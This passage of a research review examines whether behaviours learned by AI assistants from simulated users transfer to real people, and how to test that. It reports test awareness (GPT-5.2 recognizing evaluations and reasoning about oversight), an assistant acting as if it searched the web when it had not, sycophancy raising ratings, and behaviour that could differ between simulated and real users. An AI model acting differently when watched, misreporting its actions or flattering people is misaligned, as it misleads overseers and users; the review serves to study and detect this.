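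Wu and colleagues' success with people is somewhat surprising, because training with a plain role-play simulator brought no measurable benefit in the 283-person writing study by Suh and colleagues. Both teams gave the simulated user similar instructions. One possible explanation is that Wu and colleagues directly rewarded shorter and more interactive conversations, which an assistant can learn to hold by practising with a fairly unrealistic partner. Another is that participants in the Wu study judged a whole conversation and the finished document, while participants in the Suh study compared two replies at a time, which may favour a complete draft over a useful question. The two studies also used different models as assistants and simulators.

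Wu and colleagues' trial also can't show that the benefit came from simulating the conversation. Rewarding only the immediate reply gave worse results in simulation, but the researchers didn't test an assistant trained that way on people. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from rewarding interactivity.

*UserRL* trained assistants in five games and tasks with simulated users and tested them in three more. The tasks included persuading someone to change an opinion and planning a trip for a traveller who doesn't state every preference. Qwen3-32B played the users in training. When GPT-4o played the user in testing, a 4-billion-parameter assistant scored 0.51 in trip planning, up from 0.14 before training. Its score hardly changed, from 1.74 to 1.81, in a task it hadn't trained on that rewarded clarifying questions about vague requests. The assistant seems to have learned to ask about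 the kinds of preference it met in training more than to ask clarifying questions in general.

Five students took the simulator's place in two games. In one, the assistant has to guess what the user is thinking of. The smaller assistant guessed correctly in 61% of games when GPT-4o played the user and 78% when the students did. The students' hints probably helped. When an assistant asked about an event, for example, a student might add that it happened "in the past, but not that far" back, whereas GPT-4o tended to answer only yes, no or maybe. The higher score doesn't show that training helped, because the original model didn't play with the students. They may have been easier to play with because they wanted the assistant to win.

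### Persuading and advising

Persuasion is easy to measure because the person either agrees or doesn't. Yu and colleagues found that an assistant trained with varied simulators also did better with people. In a 200-person study, Liang and colleagues found that feedback given after simulated consequences produced more useful shopping advice than immediate feedback did.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained assistants to make recruitment calls for a food-delivery company. A language model plays either a restaurant owner who may join a paid advertising campaign or a courier who may sign up for a rush-hour bonus. Each simulated person has three to six hidden concerns, such as cost. They become noticeably more willing only when the assistant resolves a concern, and less willing if the assistant promises too much. The reward is 1 if the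 person accepts and −1 if they refuse.

Training raised an 8-billion-parameter assistant's acceptance rate with simulated restaurant owners from 26.2% to 48.5%. In a further test, six language models played the owners, and the assistant improved with all of them, by 13.8 points on average. But all six received the same kind of profile and instructions, so if real owners refuse for reasons missing from the profiles, or stay unconvinced after a good answer, all six will be wrong in the same way.

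More than 100,000 recorded calls helped make the simulated owners' language and reactions realistic, and specialists helped write their concerns. Experts read 500 simulated calls and found a reason in the conversation for 94.8% of the owners' decisions, compared with 71.4% for an older simulator. This makes the decisions understandable, but real owners might have decided differently.

The researchers also had language models rate how proactive the assistants were, but a higher rating did not always mean that an assistant persuaded more simulated owners. Part of the training taught the assistant to imitate a copy of itself that could see the owner's concerns. A smaller assistant trained only in this way, without any reward based on the owner's final decision or changing willingness, became pushy. Its proactivity rating rose from 3.11 to 3.23 out of 5, but its acceptance rate among simulated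 owners fell from 46.3% to 38.7%.

### Teaching

A tutor could be rewarded for how much better a simulated student solves problems after the lesson than before. But the language model playing the student can often already solve the problem, so it may act confused and then suddenly seem to understand, whether or not the explanation was good. A tutor could also raise the student's score by giving away the answer.

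Some tasks called tutoring don't use such a reward. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B plays a student who reveals a maths problem only bit by bit. The assistant has to ask for the missing parts and then solve the problem, and a language model checks whether its answer is correct. The assistant gets full marks for solving the problem even if the student learns nothing.

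The paper's main contribution is a way to divide the final reward between turns, using a second model trained to estimate how much each turn contributed to the outcome. This consistently gave better results than sharing the reward equally in tutoring, document writing and medical advice. In the tutoring example, the method gave the most credit to the first reply, where the assistant clarified the problem. Clarifying the problem first could also be useful in real teaching, but these scores come from simulated users and don't measure how much a real student would learn.

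### Adapting to people and supporting them

Wang, Yin and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Wisconsin (*PB-GRPO*, 2026) trained an assistant to find out whether someone describing a problem wants advice or wants someone to listen. They wrote 128 personas with 32 different hidden preferences. One persona is a 20-year-old design student who is worn out because her father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She opens up if the assistant listens, and withdraws if it gives advice or mentions other successful designers.

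Their algorithm changes one part of GRPO's formula for the advantage, replacing the group's own standard deviation:

advantage = (score − average for this user) / standard deviation across users with the same preference

Suppose four attempts with the same user score 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71. Ordinary GRPO turns these tiny differences into advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if the scores had been 0.2 and 0.9. If the standard deviation across similar users is 0.1, the new advantages are only −0.05 and +0.05, so what is probably noise affects training less.

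With 100 new personas, the assistant satisfied the user in 63.8% of conversations, compared with 54.6% for ordinary GRPO. But Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and judged whether they were satisfied, in both training and testing. The paper acknowledges that no human checked the scores. It also doesn't give a success rate for the original model.

The task may also be easier than it sounds, because the assistant apparently receives a description of the user and their situation, with only the preference and the rules for reacting removed. In the published example, the description of the situation already says that the student wants space to talk instead of another list of things to improve. Real people seldom come with such a description, so an assistant that had learned to rely on it would have to guess what they want.

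In SOTOPIA, an older line of work, language models act out social situations in which each character has a private goal. According to the tutoring paper by Wang and colleagues, Sotopia-RL, the reinforcement-learning version of SOTOPIA, uses a language model to score each turn against fixed criteria. This gives more detailed feedback than a single final score, but the trained model still learns social behaviour that another model scores highly.

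Practice at acting out such situations also doesn't seem to make a model good at imitating people in general. *MIMESIS* reports that Sotopia-7B scored 38.2 on a broad set of simulation tests, the lowest of the five published simulators it compares, although the model did much better on the social part.

### Patterns in the human tests

| Behaviour | Simulated partner in training | Test with people | Result |
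|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues | Imitation of human players | Yes | Better than self-play in most kitchens |
| Cooperating in Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues | Varied agents in varied kitchens | 73 people | Highest score of six methods |
| Collaborating on a document, Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini in the user's role | 201 people | Higher ratings and 10.4% less time than with the original |
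| Helping with writing, Suh and colleagues | Role-play or fine-tuned simulator | 283 people | Benefit only with the fine-tuned simulator |
| Asking questions in guessing games, *UserRL* | Qwen3-32B in the user's role | 5 students | Higher scores than with GPT-4o, original not tested |
| Customer service, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | Evolved personas | 36 people | 36.4% of tasks completed instead of 29.5%, possibly by chance |
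| Persuasion and cooperation, Yu and colleagues | Varied or co-trained simulators | Yes | Better than training with one simulator |
| Shopping advice, Liang and colleagues | Customers who learn the outcome | 200 people | More benefit than with immediate feedback |
| Recruitment calls, Zhang and colleagues | Owners and couriers with hidden concerns | Acceptance measured only in simulation | 48.5% acceptance instead of 26.2% |
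| Maths tutoring, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B as the student | Scored only in simulation | More correct answers than with other rewards |
| Adapting and listening, Wang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 with personas | None | 63.8% success instead of 54.6%, judged by the simulator's own model |
| Emotional support, *RLVER* | DeepSeek-V3 with an emotion score | Scored only in simulation | Average score 79.2 instead of 13.3 |

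The table gives some support to the idea that simulated practice helps most with open-ended tasks, where success depends on what the person wants. The clearest gains over an original model are in writing. On WildBench conversations, Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator made a large difference in creative writing but no significant difference in maths or coding. However, none of these trials had people do both open-ended and checkable tasks to compare the results. Wu and colleagues also trained assistants for coding and maths, but their participants only wrote documents.

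A small gain on a checkable task may be more convincing than a larger gain in document ratings. Researchers can check whether a soup was served or a television had the right features within the experiment, whereas a document's rating mainly shows that its author was pleased with it. None of the trials directly measured whether an assistant disagrees honestly when a person is wrong, although Liang and colleagues came close by testing whether an assistant tells customers the truth about a product.

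There is much less evidence about long interactions. In *CooT*, a game of Overcooked lasted about 40 seconds. The writing sessions lasted around half an hour, and in both writing studies the better assistant's advantage tended to grow as the conversation went on. This suggests that the benefit doesn't fade within a session, but it doesn't show that the benefit lasts for weeks. Later effects matter most in teaching and emotional support, since a student has to remember the lesson and a lonely person has to manage after the conversation ends. These are also the behaviours for which the studies here measured success only in simulation.

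The published results probably look better than a complete record would. Suppose a training method improves people's scores by 3 points, and each trial has a standard error of 3 points. If researchers publish only gains of more than 6 points, about one trial in six will qualify, and every published gain will be more than twice the true gain. A developer who finds no benefit with people can also report only the simulated results, and readers won't know that a human test took place.

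Failures do get published, but usually as baselines that a new method beats. Carroll and colleagues reported that self-play did poorly, and Suh and colleagues reported that plain role-play brought no clear benefit, both in comparison with a method that worked better. Such comparisons may be slightly unfair, because researchers tend to spend more effort on their own method. In Overcooked, one team's winner often becomes the next team's baseline. For example, Fictitious Co-Play, which once represented training with diverse partners, was one of the five agents that lost in the 73-person study.

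## How to detect that a behaviour has not transferred

A trial with people can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, so a developer can't run one after every change to the training. Cheaper checks can reveal some failures earlier, and the cheapest require only a second simulator. The most informative checks require people who use the assistant for something they care about.

### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

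In cross-simulator evaluation, the developer tests an assistant with simulated users that weren't used in its training. Suh and colleagues did this with goals from WildChat conversations they had held out of training. The scores below are the judges' ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100, with a margin of error of at most 0.4. The simulator in the last row was fine-tuned on conversations from a different period, with different chatbots.

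| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Assistant trained with role-play | Assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with role-play users, but the one trained with role-play scores 9.6 points lower than the other when tested with fine-tuned users. A developer who tested each assistant only with the type of simulated user it was trained with would see 88.5 for the first and 82.5 for the second, and would wrongly choose the first.

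Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. The role-play users are cooperative, while the fine-tuned ones hold back information and make ambiguous requests. Even the original assistant scores 7.6 points higher with the role-play users. The fall from 88.5 to 72.9 therefore doesn't measure how much of the improvement failed to transfer.

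The length of the test conversations matters too. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to one trained with role-play users in conversations that began with a real message. When tested with role-play users, each assistant scored about the same in long conversations as in short ones. With fine-tuned users, both did worse as the conversation went on, and the assistant trained with role-play users declined faster. It had little practice with unclear follow-up messages, and a poor answer to one makes the conversation even less like those it was trained on. A test of one or two rounds would have missed most of the difference.

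A developer could still draw the wrong conclusion about people from the table. The assistant trained with role-play beats the original by 12 points with both fine-tuned simulators, yet people had no clear preference between the two assistants. One possible reason is that the same two judges scored both the training and this test. A habit that those judges score highly raises the result with every simulator, so it is worth changing the judges as well as the simulated users.

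All the simulators may also share a flaw. If no simulated user looks up references, an assistant that invents them will do well with every simulator. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones from 16 areas of use. The simulated users tended not to reproduce the misunderstandings and other friction that real users bring, which could make test results too optimistic. A high score with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore only weak evidence of transfer, although a low score is good evidence of over-specialization.

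Testing with simulators built in different ways reduces this risk. The nine test users in *MIMESIS* included published simulators such as Ditto and Sotopia-7B, and three of the eight test environments were new to the assistants.

Apparent over-specialization can also be noise. In the experiment with two simulator sizes in *Not Every User Says It All*, each assistant initially had an advantage with the simulator it trained with, but this advantage disappeared with further training. The experiment used only 34 test tasks and one training run per assistant.

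### Telling simulated conversations from real ones

Another check, described in *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), is to train a classifier to distinguish simulated users from real ones. The developer mixes real and simulated conversations, trains the classifier on some and tests it on the rest. If the two kinds are identical, the classifier can only guess, and with equal numbers of each it will be right about half the time.

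The result also gives a minimum for the distance between the two collections of conversations. If *d* is that distance, on the same scale from 0 to 2 as the simulator error δ, then

highest possible accuracy = 0.5 + *d*/4

The classifier that Mehri and colleagues used was correct about 95% of the time for GPT-5.4 in coding conversations, so *d* is at least 1.8.

If a classifier can tell simulated users from real ones, the assistant may be able to as well. It could then apply what it has learned only to simulated users, a concern that *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* also raises. For example, if simulated users write neat, complete sentences, the assistant may learn to ask a clarifying question when an ambiguous request is neatly written, but still guess when someone types "fix this pls". Training never penalizes this guessing because no simulated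 user writes that way.

The classifier can't show that this has happened, because it may rely on something the assistant ignores, such as how often users type a dash. Low accuracy can mislead too, because the classifier may be weak or have too little data. It may also need many messages, as *DIAL*'s classifier did.

A language model can classify users as human or simulated without further training. *ConvApparel* (2026) gives a model a whole transcript and a list of typical signs, such as perfectly rational behaviour, and asks it to label the user. But a list like this directs the model towards known differences, so the model may overlook new ones.

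### Replaying real conversations

A developer can check whether the assistant behaves differently with real users without recruiting anyone. The developer takes recorded conversations with real and simulated users, cuts each one off after a user message, has the new assistant write the next reply, and counts how often the behaviour occurs. If the assistant asks a question after 50% of ambiguous simulated requests but only 15% of equally ambiguous real ones, the habit of asking has not fully transferred.

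Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this method at OpenAI to predict how often new models would misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They also compared how GPT-5.2 reasons in ordinary tests and in real use:

| | Ordinary tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
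| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The model's awareness also affected its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the replayed conversations, according to another model that read its reasoning.

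These tests show that GPT-5.2, a recent model, easily recognizes artificial situations and sometimes acts on this. They don't show that it would treat a simulated user differently from a real one, because they mostly differed from real use in obvious ways, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes cues in the task from cues in the environment, which includes the user's messages. An odd task distorts a test less if real users bring the same odd tasks, because the model will be equally suspicious in real use. Suspicion caused by an unrealistic simulated user would arise only in the test. Developers can also compare how often a model mentions being tested in simulation and in real use, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

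Giving a simulator more information can make its simulations much harder to recognize. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the software tools that their coding assistant calls. A second model then compared the real and simulated versions of each session and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. A user simulator might also need to know much more about the person's situation than a one-line goal provides.

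For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made of deliberately difficult prompts. But it underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the real figure was 35.2. Outside researchers can replay conversations from WildChat instead of private records, though this predicted which of two models would do better only 63.9% of the time.

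For social behaviour, the main limitation of the replay test is that it ends before the person reacts. It can show whether the new assistant points out a flaw in someone's plan, but not whether it would stand by its criticism once the person objected. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from an older assistant.

### Comparing rankings

A simulator can give unrealistic scores and still be useful for choosing between assistants, as long as it ranks them correctly. In robotics, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* with the sim-to-real correlation, the Pearson correlation between several policies' scores in simulation and in reality.

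In one study, researchers scanned a room and built a copy of it in a simulator, then had nine navigation policies follow the same routes in both. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute. With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success with the real robot varied widely.

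One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls it hit. Some policies had learned to use this as a shortcut, but the real robot stops when it touches a wall. After the researchers turned off sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844. They had searched for the settings that gave the best correlation for these nine policies, so it would probably be lower for new ones.

The same calculation works for assistants. Suppose a developer has four and tests them with simulated users and with people. The table shows two possible outcomes of the human test:

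| Assistant | Score with simulated users | Score with people, case 1 | Score with people, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 78 | 57 | 57 |
| C | 85 | 66 | 66 |
| D | 91 | 71 | 48 |
| Correlation with simulation | – | 0.997 | 0.10 |

In case 1, the simulator overrates every assistant by about 20 points but ranks them correctly. The developer chooses D, which is also the best with real people. In case 2, D has learned to exploit the simulator. The developer still chooses D, which scores 18 points lower than C with real people.

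Correlation doesn't measure how far apart wrongly ordered policies are in their real scores. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure that does, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the largest difference in real scores between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. It then averages these differences over all the policies. In case 2, the differences are 2 for A, 9 for B, and 18 for both C and D, so the average is 11.75. In case 1, the average is 0.

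Robot simulators now do well on such tests. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low, but the simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent with people. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. Two had been trained further on people's preferences, one received a description of the user in its instructions, and one was unmodified. GPT-4o then played each participant, talked to the same four models and ranked them.

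Across all participants, GPT-4o ranked the four models in the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.98. Random guessing would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting that order right. When GPT-4o instead ranked the models after reading the real conversations, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.99, but the top two models swapped places. People had rated those two only 1.46 points apart on a 100-point scale. A high correlation can come from a few large differences, so it doesn't guarantee the right order for two similar versions, which developers often need to choose between.

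The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals. After its own conversations, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. A developer could use such a simulation to compare models for a whole population, but not to check whether an assistant has adapted to a particular person.

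None of the four models had trained with simulated users, so the study couldn't reveal the kind of exploitation in case 2. A more demanding test would include copies of the assistant saved at several stages of its training with the simulator. It should also compare conversation quality and result quality separately, as *SimulatorArena* (2025) does, because a simulator might rank assistants correctly on one but not the other.

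### How many people a trial needs

A direct test of transfer has people compare the trained assistant with the original, without knowing which is which. If training made no difference, each should win half the time. Suppose the true win rate of the trained assistant is 58%, as in the trial by Suh and colleagues. The number of independent judgements needed to detect this is

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.58 × 0.42))² / (0.58 − 0.5)² ≈ 304

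The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if there is no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Smaller differences require far more judgements, and detecting a true win rate of 54% takes about 1,220.

Several judgements from one person count for less than the same number from different people, because someone who likes long answers will probably choose them every time. If each person makes *m* choices and the correlation between them is ρ (rho), the trial needs

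*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

judgements. With five choices per person and a correlation of 0.2, that is 304 × 1.8, or about 547 choices from 110 people. Asking each person several times still reduces the number of participants, but a developer who treats all the choices as independent will be too confident in the result.

Suh and colleagues had at least 450 choices from at least 90 people for each pair of assistants. To allow for the repeated choices, they calculated their intervals by resampling whole conversations. The intervals were about ±4 points, which suggests that the correlation was weaker than in this example.

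A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that transfer failed, since the trial may have been too small. The developer should decide in advance what gain would be worthwhile and check whether the confidence interval rules it out. For the assistant trained with plain role-play, the upper end of the interval for its win rate against the original was 54.9%. This trial is good evidence against the training if only a win rate of 55% or more would justify it, but the question is still open if 52% would be enough.

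Side-by-side trials also have a weakness when they are used to test social behaviour. In the design Suh and colleagues used, the conversation continues from whichever reply the person prefers, so each assistant often works with a history that the other partly wrote. An assistant that asks good questions early may lose that round and never get to use the answers. Giving people a complete conversation with each assistant avoids this, but it takes longer and yields fewer judgements.

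### Combining many simulated results with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human results to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result)

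The first average comes from many simulated tests. The second comes from a few tests that the researchers ran both in simulation and in reality, and it corrects the simulator's bias.

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated customer-service tasks. The developer then draws another 100 tasks at random from the same source, and tries each with both a person and a simulated user:

| | Succeeds with the person | Fails with the person |
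|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the simulated user | 60 | 18 |
| Fails with the simulated user | 2 | 20 |

The assistant succeeds in 62 of these tasks with people and 78 with simulated users, so the correction is −16 points. The estimate for people is 80 − 16 = 64%. Its standard error is about 4.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the human results alone. The developer would need about 124 human tests to reach the same precision without the simulator.

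The benefit depends on whether the simulator succeeds and fails on the same tasks as people. In the example, the correlation between simulated and human results is 0.58. If it were zero, the standard error would rise to 6.5 points, and the simulated results would make the estimate worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that prevents this by multiplying every simulated result by a weight, λ. Setting λ to 0 removes the simulated results from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. In the example, a λ of about 0.6 lowers the standard error to 4.0 points.

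Badithela and colleagues found similar savings with a robot arm. When the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, the method needed more than 25% fewer real tests. The saving was more than 20% at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at a correlation close to zero. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a growing number of researchers use the same approach to combine cheap ratings from language models with a few human ones.

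The correction applies only to the assistant that took part in the human tests, because training can widen the gap. So to measure transfer, a developer needs new human tests of the trained assistant, and the method makes each test somewhat more informative.

### Groups hidden in the average

An improvement that transfers on average may not reach everyone. If 90% of users gain 5 points and 10% lose 20, the average gain is still 2.5 points.

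In Seshadri and colleagues' customer-service study, the assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. The gap was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The difference between the dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

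The average with simulated customers was close to the average for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points above the average for speakers of African American English. The study tested an existing assistant, so it can't show whether training with simulated users would widen this difference. A transfer test would have to compare each group's results before and after training.

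Such comparisons need large trials. Measuring the difference in gains between two equally large groups takes about four times as many people as measuring the overall gain with the same precision. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, on average one group will appear to differ even if none does. It is therefore best to choose a few groups in advance, particularly those the simulator represents poorly.

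### Monitoring after release

After release, a developer can check whether the predictions from simulation were right. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI fix their predictions and grading instructions before looking at the results, then apply the same instructions to real conversations. They check whether any new type of misbehaviour has appeared, whether known types have become more or less common, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

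A developer could do the same for social behaviour. Suppose 8% of simulated users have to repeat a request after the assistant's reply, but 20% of real users do. The assistant is probably misunderstanding people in ways that the simulator doesn't reproduce. The developer could find these misunderstandings in the recorded conversations and use them to improve the simulator.

Comparing behaviour before and after release can mislead because the users and their requests also change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Randomly assigning users to the old or new assistant over the same period largely avoids this problem.

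Engagement is a poor substitute for asking people what they think. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the model that people talked to first or wrote to most was their stated favourite in only about 30 to 39% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. People may write more because they enjoy the conversation, or because the assistant keeps misunderstanding them.

Monitoring also misses failures that are rare or whose effects appear outside the recorded conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The sample may also leave out important users. OpenAI's study included only people who allowed the company to use their data, and it excluded temporary chats and business accounts. People who follow bad advice and never return leave no record of what happened next.

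### What to measure besides preference

People can prefer the trained assistant in a trial even if it has learned to flatter them. Kirk and colleagues found that the two models trained on people's preferences scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy than the other two, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after accounting for length and other traits. People rated these models four to six points above the original, and flattery might explain about one of those points. This association doesn't prove that flattery caused the higher ratings, but it suggests that some of what raises ratings in a preference trial may be bad for people.

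Checking whether the task is complete is not enough to tell whether a behaviour has transferred. Zhou and colleagues found that τ-bench's automatic database check was largely unrelated to how people rated the service. Their survey let people report that the assistant had correctly explained why a rule prevented it from helping, which a simple question about whether the task succeeded would miss.

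Researchers can test understanding by taking the assistant away and asking the person to explain the answer or solve a similar problem. People whose assistant just did the work for them should do worse than people whose assistant taught them the method.

Researchers can test whether an assistant has misled people by using tasks where the researchers know the facts and the participants don't. They ask participants what they believe, and how confident they are, before and after the conversation. An honest assistant should move people towards the truth and leave them unsure where the evidence is weak. If some participants start with a false belief that the assistant has to correct, the task would also test whether it disagrees honestly.

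Regret takes longer to measure. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, satisfaction was almost the same for both assistants until people learned what they had bought. For advice about a job or a relationship, researchers might have to contact people again weeks later and ask whether they followed the advice, what happened, and whether they would make the same choice again. They would also have to include people who stopped using the assistant, since they are the most likely to regret its advice.
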